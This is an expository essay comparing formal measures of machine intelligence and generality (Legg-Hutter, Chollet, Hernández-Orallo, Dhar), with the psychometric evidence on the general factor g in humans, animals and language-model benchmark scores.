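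Nobody can compute Υ exactly. To find K(μ), one would have to check whether any shorter program also describes the environment, but some of those programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a random sample of environments instead, and Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Υ also depends on the choice of reference computer. Switching computers changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a change of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million, and Legg and Hutter admit that the choice can change which of two agents scores higher.

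Υ also depends only on what an agent does. A table listing the action a learner would choose after every possible history, up to some length, is also an agent, and it earns the same rewards as the learner until the history exceeds that length. Because total reward is at most 1 in each environment and a finite number of environments carry nearly all the weight, a large enough table can get arbitrarily close to the learner's score. Legg and Hutter accept this, writing that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic look-up table.

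The two sorters are a small example of this. Suppose each correct answer adds 0.01 to a task's score and all tasks have the same weight, w. The rulebook's expected score is 0.90 on each of the ten tasks, for a total of 9.0w. The learner is expected to get 10 of its 20 guesses and 72 of the other 80 items right, which gives 0.82 per task and a lower total of 8.2w. If the tester adds ten unfamiliar tasks, the rulebook's expected score is 0.50 on each and the learner's is 0.82, so the learner leads by 16.4w to 14.0w. But the programmer can write ten more rules and raise the rulebook's total to 18.0w.

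An agent can therefore raise its score as much by having many separate abilities as by learning. Learning is far more practical than writing a rule for every environment, but it earns no extra score under the formula. Transfer between environments doesn't affect the score, since the agent starts each one with an empty history. Transfer can still help within a single environment that contains several tasks in a row, such as one that teaches chess and then shogi.

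### No free lunch

Economists and computer scientists have questioned the preference for simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler ones more weight. If all problems are instead weighted equally, the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no algorithm outperforms any other on average.

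Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider algorithms that search for a good point in a finite set, where each point has one of a finite set of values. An algorithm examines points one at a time, choosing each based on the values it has already seen. They prove that all such algorithms do equally well after examining the same number of distinct points, when performance is averaged over every possible way of assigning values to points. On this average, an algorithm that moves towards higher values is no better at finding the highest point than one that moves towards lower values, and neither beats a random search.

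For example, suppose three closed boxes each contain either a coin or nothing, so there are eight possible arrangements. Finding a coin in the first box leaves four arrangements, and the second box contains a coin in two of them, the same proportion as before. If all eight arrangements are equally likely, opening one box gives no information about the others, and no strategy for choosing the next box can help. But if the boxes are either all full or all empty, opening one reveals what is in the other two.

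The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that the problems have no structure in common. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that it holds for a set of equally likely problems exactly when the set includes, for each problem, every version with the same values shuffled among the points. For example, a set of landscapes that included the Alps would also have to include every version of the Alps cut into square metres and rearranged. They think the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

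Supporters of universal intelligence also reject the no free lunch theorem's assumption that all environments are equally likely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption absurd for real situations and notes that it would make general learning futile. The theorem does not apply to Υ, which does not weight environments equally. For neural networks, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that the networks' built-in biases happen to suit it.

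These replies are right that useful generality is possible, but they don't show which algorithm has it. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that he and Macready never meant to recommend treating all problems as equally likely. He argues that an algorithm does well only when it suits the problems it faces, and that knowing some problems are more common than others is not enough to choose an algorithm. In his example, a scientist tests several methods on held-out data and picks the worst one. Averaged over all possible problems, this does as well as picking the best, so even choosing the method that has worked best relies on an assumption about the world.

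People rely on such assumptions too. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that humans are very good at finding a short route through a few dots on a page, probably because the task resembles finding their way around. When psychologists ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than one of the simplest possible rules.

The theorem helps the integration view in one way, by describing a world where transfer is impossible because nothing learned about one part of a problem applies to any other part. A rulebook would still work there if its author already knew the answers, but a learner's accuracy would stay at 50%. The possible gain from transfer therefore depends on both the system and how much structure its tasks share.

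### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Chollet has the same objection to Υ as to benchmark scores: developers can buy skill with training data, or by building the solution in. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. For a chosen set of tasks, which he calls the scope, it is the average of

ω × θ × Σ prob(C) × GD / (P + E)

over all tasks in the scope. The sum runs over the courses of training that bring the system up to the required level of skill.

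| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| ω | how much the tester values this task |
| θ | the level of skill the system has to reach |
| prob(C) | the probability of a particular course of training, C |
| P (priors) | the share of the solution that the system already contains at the start |
| E (experience) | the relevant information, new to the system, that training supplies, as a share of the solution |
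| GD (generalisation difficulty) | the share of the solution still missing, given the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training |

"The solution" is the shortest program that reaches skill θ. Chollet measures the shares in bits, again using Kolmogorov complexity, so his formula is no easier to compute than Υ.

Generalisation difficulty, the least familiar part, is high when the simplest rule that works in training needs a lot of changes before it works in the test. In one of his examples, a system learns to label points on a line from two training points, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

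The rulebook contains the whole solution to every task, so P = 1. Nothing is missing, so GD = 0. With ω = 1 and θ = 0.9, it scores 0.9 × 0 / 1 = 0, and it would still score zero if the programmer wrote a million more rules. Suppose the learner's starting state supplies 20% of each solution, the twenty examples supply information worth another 50%, and GD is 0.35. If training always succeeds, the learner scores 0.9 × 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.45. A slower learner that needed twice as much new information would score 0.26, other things being equal.

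This ranking matches most people's intuition about the two sorters, and it is the main advantage of Chollet's formula over Υ. Legg and Hutter also want to measure fast learning, and they say that solving a hard problem immediately reflects experience, not intelligence. But their formula subtracts nothing for what a programmer built into the agent beforehand.

Chollet's formula has the opposite weakness, because it gives no credit for useful knowledge a system already has. Built-in knowledge lowers the score both by raising P and by reducing GD. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether it accounts for the whole intuitive notion. Chollet does not claim that it does, and offers his definition as a useful one among several.

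Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, separates skill from learning much more simply. He calls a system's problem-solving score at time t, S(t), its "skill" and argues that the score's rate of change, S′(t), is closer to what people mean by intelligence. Both sorters end at S = 0.9, but the rulebook's rate is always zero, while the learner goes from 0.5 to 0.9 over twenty examples, an average gain of 0.02 per example. Wang says the final score is a fair guide to the rate among people because they all start from roughly the same place, which computer systems do not.

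Neither the rate of learning nor Chollet's ratio measures transfer. For simplicity, Chollet assumes that the system returns to a blank state before each new task, so nothing it learned on one task can help with the next. He says the formula could be extended to a system that keeps learning throughout its life. He also defines the distance from one task's solution to another's as the share of the second solution that remains to be found once the first is known. If a solution for Spanish supplied 70% of a solution for Portuguese, the distance would be 0.3. But this describes the overlap between two tasks, which a system might fail to use.

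### Separating generality from capability

The "Levels of AGI" grid treats performance and generality as separate quantities but does not say how to calculate generality. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, had already given formulas for a similar pair, capability and generality. They plot the proportion of tasks a system solves, ψ(h), against the tasks' difficulty, h. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. For generality they first work out the spread,

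S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M is the integral of h × ψ(h),

and define generality as 1/S. If a system solves everything up to difficulty c and nothing beyond it, then Ψ = c and M = c²/2, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Spread grows when the system fails easy tasks and solves hard ones.

Take three systems that each solve 90% of a set of tasks, with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10:

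| Where the failures are | Capability | Spread | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| only among the hardest tenth | 9 | 0 | infinite |
| evenly across all difficulties | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| only among the easiest tenth | 9 | 4.24 | 0.24 |

An average would not distinguish these systems, but they are very different to work with. Anyone who knows how hard a task is can predict whether the first system will manage it.

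In one of their studies, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs at continuing series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but missed easy ones that followed another pattern. Generality in this sense is close to what the earlier sections called balance, but the tester does not have to sort the tasks into abilities first. A system that neglects a whole kind of task will fail easy examples of it, which increases the system's spread.

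The tester needs a measure of difficulty, and the results depend on the measure chosen. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the most general program was a type of decision tree under one measure of difficulty and a support vector machine under another.

If the ten sorting tasks cover difficulties from 0 to 10, both sorters fall in the middle row of the table. The metric measures what a system can do, regardless of how it came to do it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say the metric could also be applied to learning if testers designed tasks that require a system to acquire a new skill. The learner would do better on those tasks. Their own experiments tested only skills the systems already had.

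### The proposal to measure generality in place of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue for measuring the generality of language models rather than their intelligence. They doubt two assumptions behind intelligence tests: that some fixed set of tasks can represent all others, and that a single real property explains success on those tasks. As evidence, they note that models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Chollet first presented alongside his formula, than on a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

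One definition of generality is a model's average performance over whatever distribution of tasks the evaluator cares about. In the accompanying thought experiment, engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who aims for the best average gets a robot whose learning transfers across all three sports, while one who plans only for handball and badminton gets a robot that fails at polo. But the definition doesn't require transfer, since three unconnected programs, one for each sport, could have the same average. Similarly, the two sorters both score 0.90 once the learner has seen its examples.

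Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average doesn't show where a model fails, so they add a measure of spread, which they attribute to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But they use a different formula, which measures how far the difficulties of a model's successes lie from their average. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has only 0.11, even though it can do everything the first can and much more. Both would be perfectly general under the 2021 formula.

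They also argue that testing a model on n tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating its average performance by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks would cut the error to a tenth. This is a good reason to test on many tasks, but their final bound is too optimistic. It implies that enough questions on a single task would also bring the error close to zero, but even a million games of badminton would be a poor basis for predicting how well a robot plays polo. The previous step of their proof includes a term that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, and the final bound omits it.

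### No formula measures combination

The sorters' results depend heavily on the definition:

| Measure | Rulebook | Learner | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Υ, ten familiar tasks | 9.0w | 8.2w | rulebook |
| Υ, with ten unfamiliar tasks added | 14.0w | 16.4w | learner |
| Chollet's efficiency | 0 | 0.45 | learner |
| Wang's rate, per example | 0 | 0.02 | learner |
| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' capability and generality | 9 and 0.33 | 9 and 0.33 | tie |
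| Dhar and colleagues' average | 0.90 | 0.90 | tie |

All of these measures treat each task as a unit, and none has a term for using several abilities together. Suppose a system has to judge whether fruit is ripe and then use the result to check the price on an invoice. If it is right 90% of the time at each step and its mistakes are independent, it should get both steps right 81% of the time. Another system with the same two scores might manage only 50% because it often loses the first result before it reaches the second step. The two systems score the same on the ten separate tasks, and if the tester adds the joint task as an eleventh, their averages are 0.89 and 0.86, a gap that few people would notice in a results table.

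Υ includes environments that require combining abilities, but gives them very little weight. If each of the ten tasks takes 20 bits to describe, and the tasks have nothing in common, a task that joins two of them takes about 40. All 45 pairs together would have about four millionths of the weight of the ten single tasks. Chollet's scope could also contain joint tasks, but a low score on one would not show whether the system had trouble with the parts or with joining them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues come closest to identifying this problem. They suggest replacing the single scale of difficulty with a graph of which skills depend on which others, but leave this to future research.

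A direct measure would compare a system's success rate on the joint task with the rate predicted from its separate scores (50% and 81% in the example). To make that prediction, the tester has to know which abilities the task uses and whether mistakes in one make mistakes in another more likely.

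## How abilities are related in human and animal minds

Humans are the only available example of general intelligence, as Tomoe Kanaya and Ali Magine note in *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* (2024). Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but they still disagree about why. Only some of their explanations involve abilities that work together or help one another.

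### Spearman's schoolboys

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. At a small preparatory school he collected the boys' examination ranks in four subjects, adjusted for age, and a ranking of their musical talent. He also measured the smallest difference in pitch each boy could hear. For the pitch and music measures, he used only the 22 of the 33 boys who took music lessons.

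He then calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. A correlation of 1 means one ranking predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't predict the other at all.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
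| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have found it in almost every set of mental tests since. Oddly, musical talent correlated more strongly with performance in Latin and Greek than with the ability to tell pitches apart.

Spearman concluded that all these activities draw on one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". If a single function produced every correlation, the correlation between two subjects would be the product of their correlations with that function. Splitting any four subjects into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations should then give the same result however the subjects are paired. Classics with French and English with mathematics gives 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53, and classics with English and French with mathematics gives 0.78 × 0.67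 = 0.52. Classics with mathematics and French with English gives 0.47, which is fairly close for so few boys.

Spearman also overstated his findings. After he corrected for measurement errors in data from a village school with 24 children, one of his formulas gave a correlation of 1.01 between general intelligence and general sharpness of the senses, and he concluded that the two coincide completely. His single-function theory was wrong too, because larger and more varied sets of tests have correlations that a single factor can't account for, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007).

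### Extracting a general factor

To extract a general factor, a statistician first rescales every test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance of k tests equal to k. The statistician then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise doubling all the weights would increase the variance. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and many researchers treat it as the general factor, or g.

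The calculation is easy if every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, r. No test then deserves more weight than another, so each gets a weight of 1/√k. The plain sum of the k scores has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, because each test contributes 1 and each test paired with each other test contributes r. Multiplying by the square of the weight, 1/k, gives 1 + (k − 1)r. As a share of the total variance, this is

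(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4 between every pair, the general factor's share of the variance is (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10, or 46%. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) write in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that the general factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores. Shalizi puts the typical figure nearer a third. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, since factor analysis, which excludes variance specific to each test, would give 40% in this example.

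| Number of tests | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 52% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 46% | 64% |
| 50 | 2% | 22% | 41% | 61% |

The top row shows that even two uncorrelated tests produce a component that accounts for half the variance, so a component's share means little unless one also knows the number of tests.

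Any set of positively correlated measurements has a general factor. Shalizi analysed ten attributes of car models and found that the leading factor essentially separated big cars from small ones. This factor summarised the data usefully, but it does not cause a car's length.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, at first rejected g and proposed seven separate abilities. These also correlated with one another, and he later accepted a general factor above them, as *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* recounts. Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is what they have learned, such as vocabulary. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test scores, and other psychologists combined his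 results with Cattell and Horn's.

The resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll model has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits or picturing a shape from another angle. These group into around ten broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge, and visual and auditory processing. The broad abilities also correlate with each other, so the top level is g. For example, someone's vocabulary predicts their general knowledge very well and their skill at rotating shapes less well, but still better than chance.

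Psychologists still disagree about how g, the general factor, relates to narrower abilities. In Carroll's pyramid, g affects test scores only through the broad abilities, while in a "bifactor" model it affects every test score directly. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reports that the bifactor model fit better in more than 90% of comparisons. The general factor itself is more stable than this disagreement suggests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites research in which the g from one set of tests correlated above 0.95 with the g from another set compiled by different people.

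Conway and colleagues call the three-level model an excellent description of how scores correlate across people, but they insist that it is not a psychological theory. The model does not specify what happens in any individual's mind.

### Four explanations for the same correlations

Suppose again that ten tests all correlate at 0.4. At least four quite different kinds of mind could produce this result.

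Spearman's followers favour a single underlying cause for the correlations between tests. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) compare the tests to cheap thermometers, whose readings agree because they all respond to the temperature. If each test correlates at 0.63 with the cause, any two tests will correlate at 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.40. The theory implies that improving the cause would improve every ability, but after a century of research there is no general agreement on what the cause is. Candidates have included mental energy, brain size, processing speed, working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and the efficiency of the mitochondria that power cells.

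Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman, thought that tests could correlate without a common cause. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. If each test uses 40 bonds out of 100, chosen at random, two tests will share 16 on average. Since 16 is 40% of 40, the tests correlate at about 0.4.

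Shalizi tried a version of this on a computer. He gave 1,000 imaginary people random amounts of 2,766 unrelated abilities, then made up 11 tests that each added together between 232 and 882 of those abilities. A single factor described 48% of the variance, compared with an average of 29% over a thousand repetitions, and the scores passed a standard test for having only one factor. He admits that the model works too well, since scores from real intelligence tests fail the one-factor test.

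A more serious problem for Thomson is that some very narrow tests are good measures of g, although they should draw on few bonds. Also, scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks must share a lot. Gavan Tredoux (2025) argues that the bonds model only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point.

The theory closest to the integration view is mutualism, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), borrowed from ecology. If lakes with clear water also have more fish and more plants, an ecologist needn't look for a hidden "lake quality", because clear water helps plants grow and plants help fish. Similarly, a child with a good short-term memory picks up better strategies, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. Each ability xᵢ grows according to

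dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

where aᵢ is its speed of growth, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from another ability, j. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, which is the ability's own limit plus the help from all the others.

Suppose that, if their abilities didn't affect each other, two children would both reach 5 in reasoning, but one would reach 10 in vocabulary and the other 5. If each ability instead adds a fifth of its level to the other, the first child reaches 11.5 in vocabulary and 7.3 in reasoning, and the second reaches 6.3 in both. The first child reasons better only because of a larger vocabulary. With ten abilities whose limits are unrelated, each needs to add only 7% of its level to every other ability to produce correlations of 0.4.

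Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory revives Thomson's idea and names the processes involved. Nearly every test requires some of the processes that control attention, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction, as well as processes specific to its content, such as words or shapes. Tests of all kinds therefore correlate, and tests with similar content correlate more, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. If the processes added up, two tests that each used 16 of 20 shared attention processes and 16 processes of their own would correlate at about 0.4.

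In the full theory, though, someone must succeed separately at each part of a problem. A person with a 90% chance of managing the attention part and a 50% chance of managing the spatial part has a 45% chance of solving the problem. Even perfect spatial skill could raise that only to 90%. Conway and colleagues simulated nine tests taken by 1,000 people with 200 uncorrelated processes, and a standard model with g at the top fitted the scores almost perfectly.

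| Explanation | What makes ten tests correlate at about 0.4 | Variance of first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One cause | each test correlates at 0.63 with it | 46% |
| Sampling | each test uses 40% of the same bonds | about 46% |
| Mutualism | each ability adds 7% of its level to every other | 46% |
| Process overlap | each test uses 16 of 20 attention processes | about 46% |

The match holds for other numbers too. The van der Maas group proved that mutualism in which all abilities help each other equally implies exactly the same correlations as a single cause that affects all tests equally. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary likewise call Thomson's and Spearman's models "statistically indistinguishable" in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), although the two models describe very different brains.

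A general factor therefore does not prove integration. Phones with separate apps would also have a general factor, because some phones have faster processors. Integration can also exist without a general factor. In a town of clones raised identically, test scores would differ only by luck and the correlations would vanish, but every clone could still combine translation, chemistry and planning to bake a safe cake.

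### Evidence on how abilities grow

Testing people once cannot distinguish these explanations, but following them over time might. If mutualism is right, people who are ahead in vocabulary should later gain more in reasoning, and vice versa. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) found this pattern in late adolescence and early adulthood. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found it again in 227 children aged six to eight, and mutualism fitted the data better than the alternatives.

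*Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* covered the ages in between by following children from seven to thirteen, some of whom had a language disorder. Each ability was linked to growth in the other, with links ranging from 0.13 to 0.28. This is probably the best evidence that human abilities strengthen one another. But the study was observational, so something else, such as good teaching, could have made both abilities grow. An experiment that trained one ability and measured the other would be more convincing.

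Process overlap theory has less support so far. It implies that several independent attention processes each explain a part of g that the others do not. When Conway and colleagues reanalysed three sets of real scores, from 243, 234 and 945 people, only one measure of attention control explained a distinct part of g. They attribute this largely to the tests, which rarely isolate a single process. They may be right, but the prediction still lacks support.

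### Brain scans and brain damage

In 2007 the neuroscientists Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 brain-imaging studies and proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory. They suggested that areas at the back and sides of the brain process what a person sees and hears. The parietal cortex, near the top and back, then combines the results into a more abstract form. The frontal cortex tests possible solutions, and another frontal area selects a response and suppresses the others. On this theory, differences in intelligence depend partly on how well the fibres between these regions carry information.

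Scans can show only that a region is active during a task or differs between people. The effects of damage are better evidence that a region is necessary. Jan Gläscher and colleagues (2010) compared test scores with the location of damage in 241 patients and found that g was lowest after damage to certain frontal and parietal areas, mostly on the left, and to the fibres connecting them. Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues (2018) studied 80 patients and found that the amount of damage to a frontal and parietal network that is active in many kinds of difficult task predicted losses of fluid intelligence. Damage to the language network predicted trouble producing words, but not losses of fluid intelligence.

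These results fit the idea that general intelligence relies on a network that many tasks share. But they fit process overlap about as well as they fit a single cause, because a network can contain several independent processes.

In studies of healthy people, brain measurements are modestly related to intelligence. A 2015 review of 88 studies, covering more than 8,000 people, found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance in IQ. Julien Dubois and colleagues (2018) used patterns of connection in the brain, taken from scans of 884 young adults at rest, to predict about 20% of the variance in g. No single region or network was essential to the prediction.

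Other findings have not been replicated. A 2009 study of 19 people reported that those with more efficient brain networks, in which signals need fewer steps between regions, had higher IQs. A 2018 study of 1,096 people found no such relationship. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, say that such failures are common. They also warn AI researchers against treating a factor that summarises a population's scores as a mechanism to build into a machine.

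Brain damage can also remove one ability and leave others almost untouched. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his epilepsy, and Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events. His IQ afterwards was 112, slightly higher than before. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) described three men with severe language damage who could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The man killed the lion", but could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and work out both.

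Jensen and Eysenck, two psychologists who defended g, used cases like these against Thomson, whose theory of randomly shared bonds implies that brain damage should weaken every ability a little. Their objection holds only if the bonds are scattered throughout the brain, and they may not be. The cases do refute the idea that all abilities are one ability. They also show why a high total score can be misleading, since Molaison could reason well about a problem in front of him but could not combine that reasoning with anything he had learned the day before.

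### General factors in other animals

Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including a maze and telling odours apart. Mice that learned one quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variance. That approaches the share found in humans, but it implies an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.2. A single factor would account for 20% of the variance even if the five tasks were unrelated, and more if some correlated by chance.

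Animals' scores on different cognitive tasks typically seem to be only weakly correlated. Poirier and colleagues (2020) collected 555 such correlations and found an average of 0.185. They concluded that the support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak. Measurement error may partly explain why the correlations are lower in animals than in people, since a bored or frightened mouse gives a noisy score, and noise lowers correlations.

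The evidence from chimpanzees is inconclusive. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2010) tested 106 of them on 15 tasks and needed two factors to describe the results, one for spatial tasks and one for the rest. Animal studies can at least exclude some explanations that are possible in humans, since differences in schooling can't explain why some mice learn faster than others.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

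Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, rejected the idea of a single general intelligence in his 1983 book *Frames of Mind*. He proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, one for understanding other people and one for understanding oneself. He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other parts of nature. He relied less on test scores than on people in whom one ability was much stronger than the others, such as patients who kept it after brain damage, or prodigies who excelled at little else.

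The main criticism of Gardner's eight intelligences is that most of them correlate. Beth Visser and colleagues (2006) gave 200 adults two tests for each intelligence. The linguistic, logical, spatial and naturalist tests, and those for understanding other people, all shared a substantial general factor. The musical and bodily tests depended on it much less. Gardner objected that most of the tests relied on language and logic, whatever they were supposed to measure. This objection is fair for some of the tests, but he has not produced a set of tests that shows the intelligences to be independent.

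Spearman's figures are also some evidence against Gardner's view, because boys with musical talent tended to do well in classics. But Spearman mentions that the school's best musician was far from the top in his studies, and a correlation of 0.63 allows for many such exceptions.

Gardner might accept all these correlations and still be right that people have several distinct intelligences, since mutualism would make distinct abilities correlate.

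## Correlations between the test scores of AI models

Psychologists find a general factor by correlating test scores across many people. Several groups of researchers have done the same across AI models, using benchmarks as the tests. In almost every case, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and the correlations are usually stronger than in people. One ability might contribute to all the scores, or several abilities might support one another. But the correlations could also come from how companies build models, since a company with more money and data can usually make its next model better at everything.

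### The first factor analyses of language models

Ryan Burnell, Han Hao, Andrew Conway and José Hernández-Orallo published the first factor analysis of language models in 2023, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). They analysed the scores of 29 models on a collection of tasks called HELM. Scores on any two tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, and the group described the results with three factors, which were comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting text). Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning, and at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). The three factors fitted the scores badly by the usual standards, which Burnell's group attributed to the small number of models.

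Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and discarded near-copies and withdrawn models, leaving 591. The twelve tests covered subjects such as law, medicine, history and school mathematics. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath it, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, but found only one, for knowledge and reading.

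They suggest two main reasons why the correlations are so high. A language model doesn't get tired or anxious, and some of the tests contain thousands of questions, so there is less noise to weaken the correlations. The tests were also all verbal, with nothing on spatial ability, memory or speed. Both reasons are probably right, but they don't seem to fully explain the correlations. The six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63 on average, while the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

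Ilić and Gignac were unsure whether the factor they had found reflected intelligence or only achievement, so they called it "artificial general ability". Language models train on an enormous amount of text that resembles the tests, and they may do well across the tests for the same reason that a student who crams for every exam does well in every subject.

### Krakauer on the rise and fall of G

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute notes that general intelligence in psychology means correlations between abilities, not simply their number. He argues that if models are approaching AGI in this sense, a single component should come to account for their scores on all tests.

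He collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to the models of December 2025. More than half of the possible scores are missing, because many newer benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out and developers have largely stopped reporting the older ones. Eight benchmarks had enough scores in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82.

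Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core tests: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). One principal component explained 90% of the variance in these scores. Part of the gap between this figure and Ilić and Gignac's 66% arises because a principal component also includes variance specific to single tests. In Ilić and Gignac's data, where the average correlation was 0.73, the first component would account for at least 75% of the variance.

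Krakauer then left out GPQA Diamond, which raised the number of models to 22, and divided the models into four periods. The last column, added here for comparison, gives the rough average that random numbers would produce.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component | Random scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 72% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | about half |
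| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | about half |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | just over 60% |

He thinks the general factor peaked while every company was building larger versions of the same kind of model, and weakened as they began to specialise. Some developers built networks that use only some of their parts for each word, while others trained models to reason at length before answering or to use tools. In the last period, a second component seems to separate models good at long searches for an answer from those good at recall.

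Krakauer's shares for the first and last periods, 79% and 64%, are almost uninformative because random numbers would give shares nearly as high. Three models can differ in only two independent ways, so the first component must account for at least half the variance whatever the scores are. Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot confirm a second factor in the last period, because the standard test doesn't work with four models and four benchmarks.

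The two middle periods provide better evidence of a general factor. Krakauer shuffled the scores 10,000 times, and only one shuffle in twenty gave the first component more than 61% of the variance with eight models, or more than 64% with seven. So there was a general factor in both periods, but whether it weakened from one to the next is much less clear. If two tests correlate at 0.90 across eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.98, and the next period's average correlation of 0.73 is well inside that range.

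The fall could also be a result of models approaching full marks. Average scores on the five core tests rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods. As models get closer to full marks, more of the remaining difference between them is noise, which lowers correlations even if no model has specialised. And when Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release, instead of dividing them into periods, the first component stayed above 90% throughout. He thinks the early models hide the decline in this version, which is possible.

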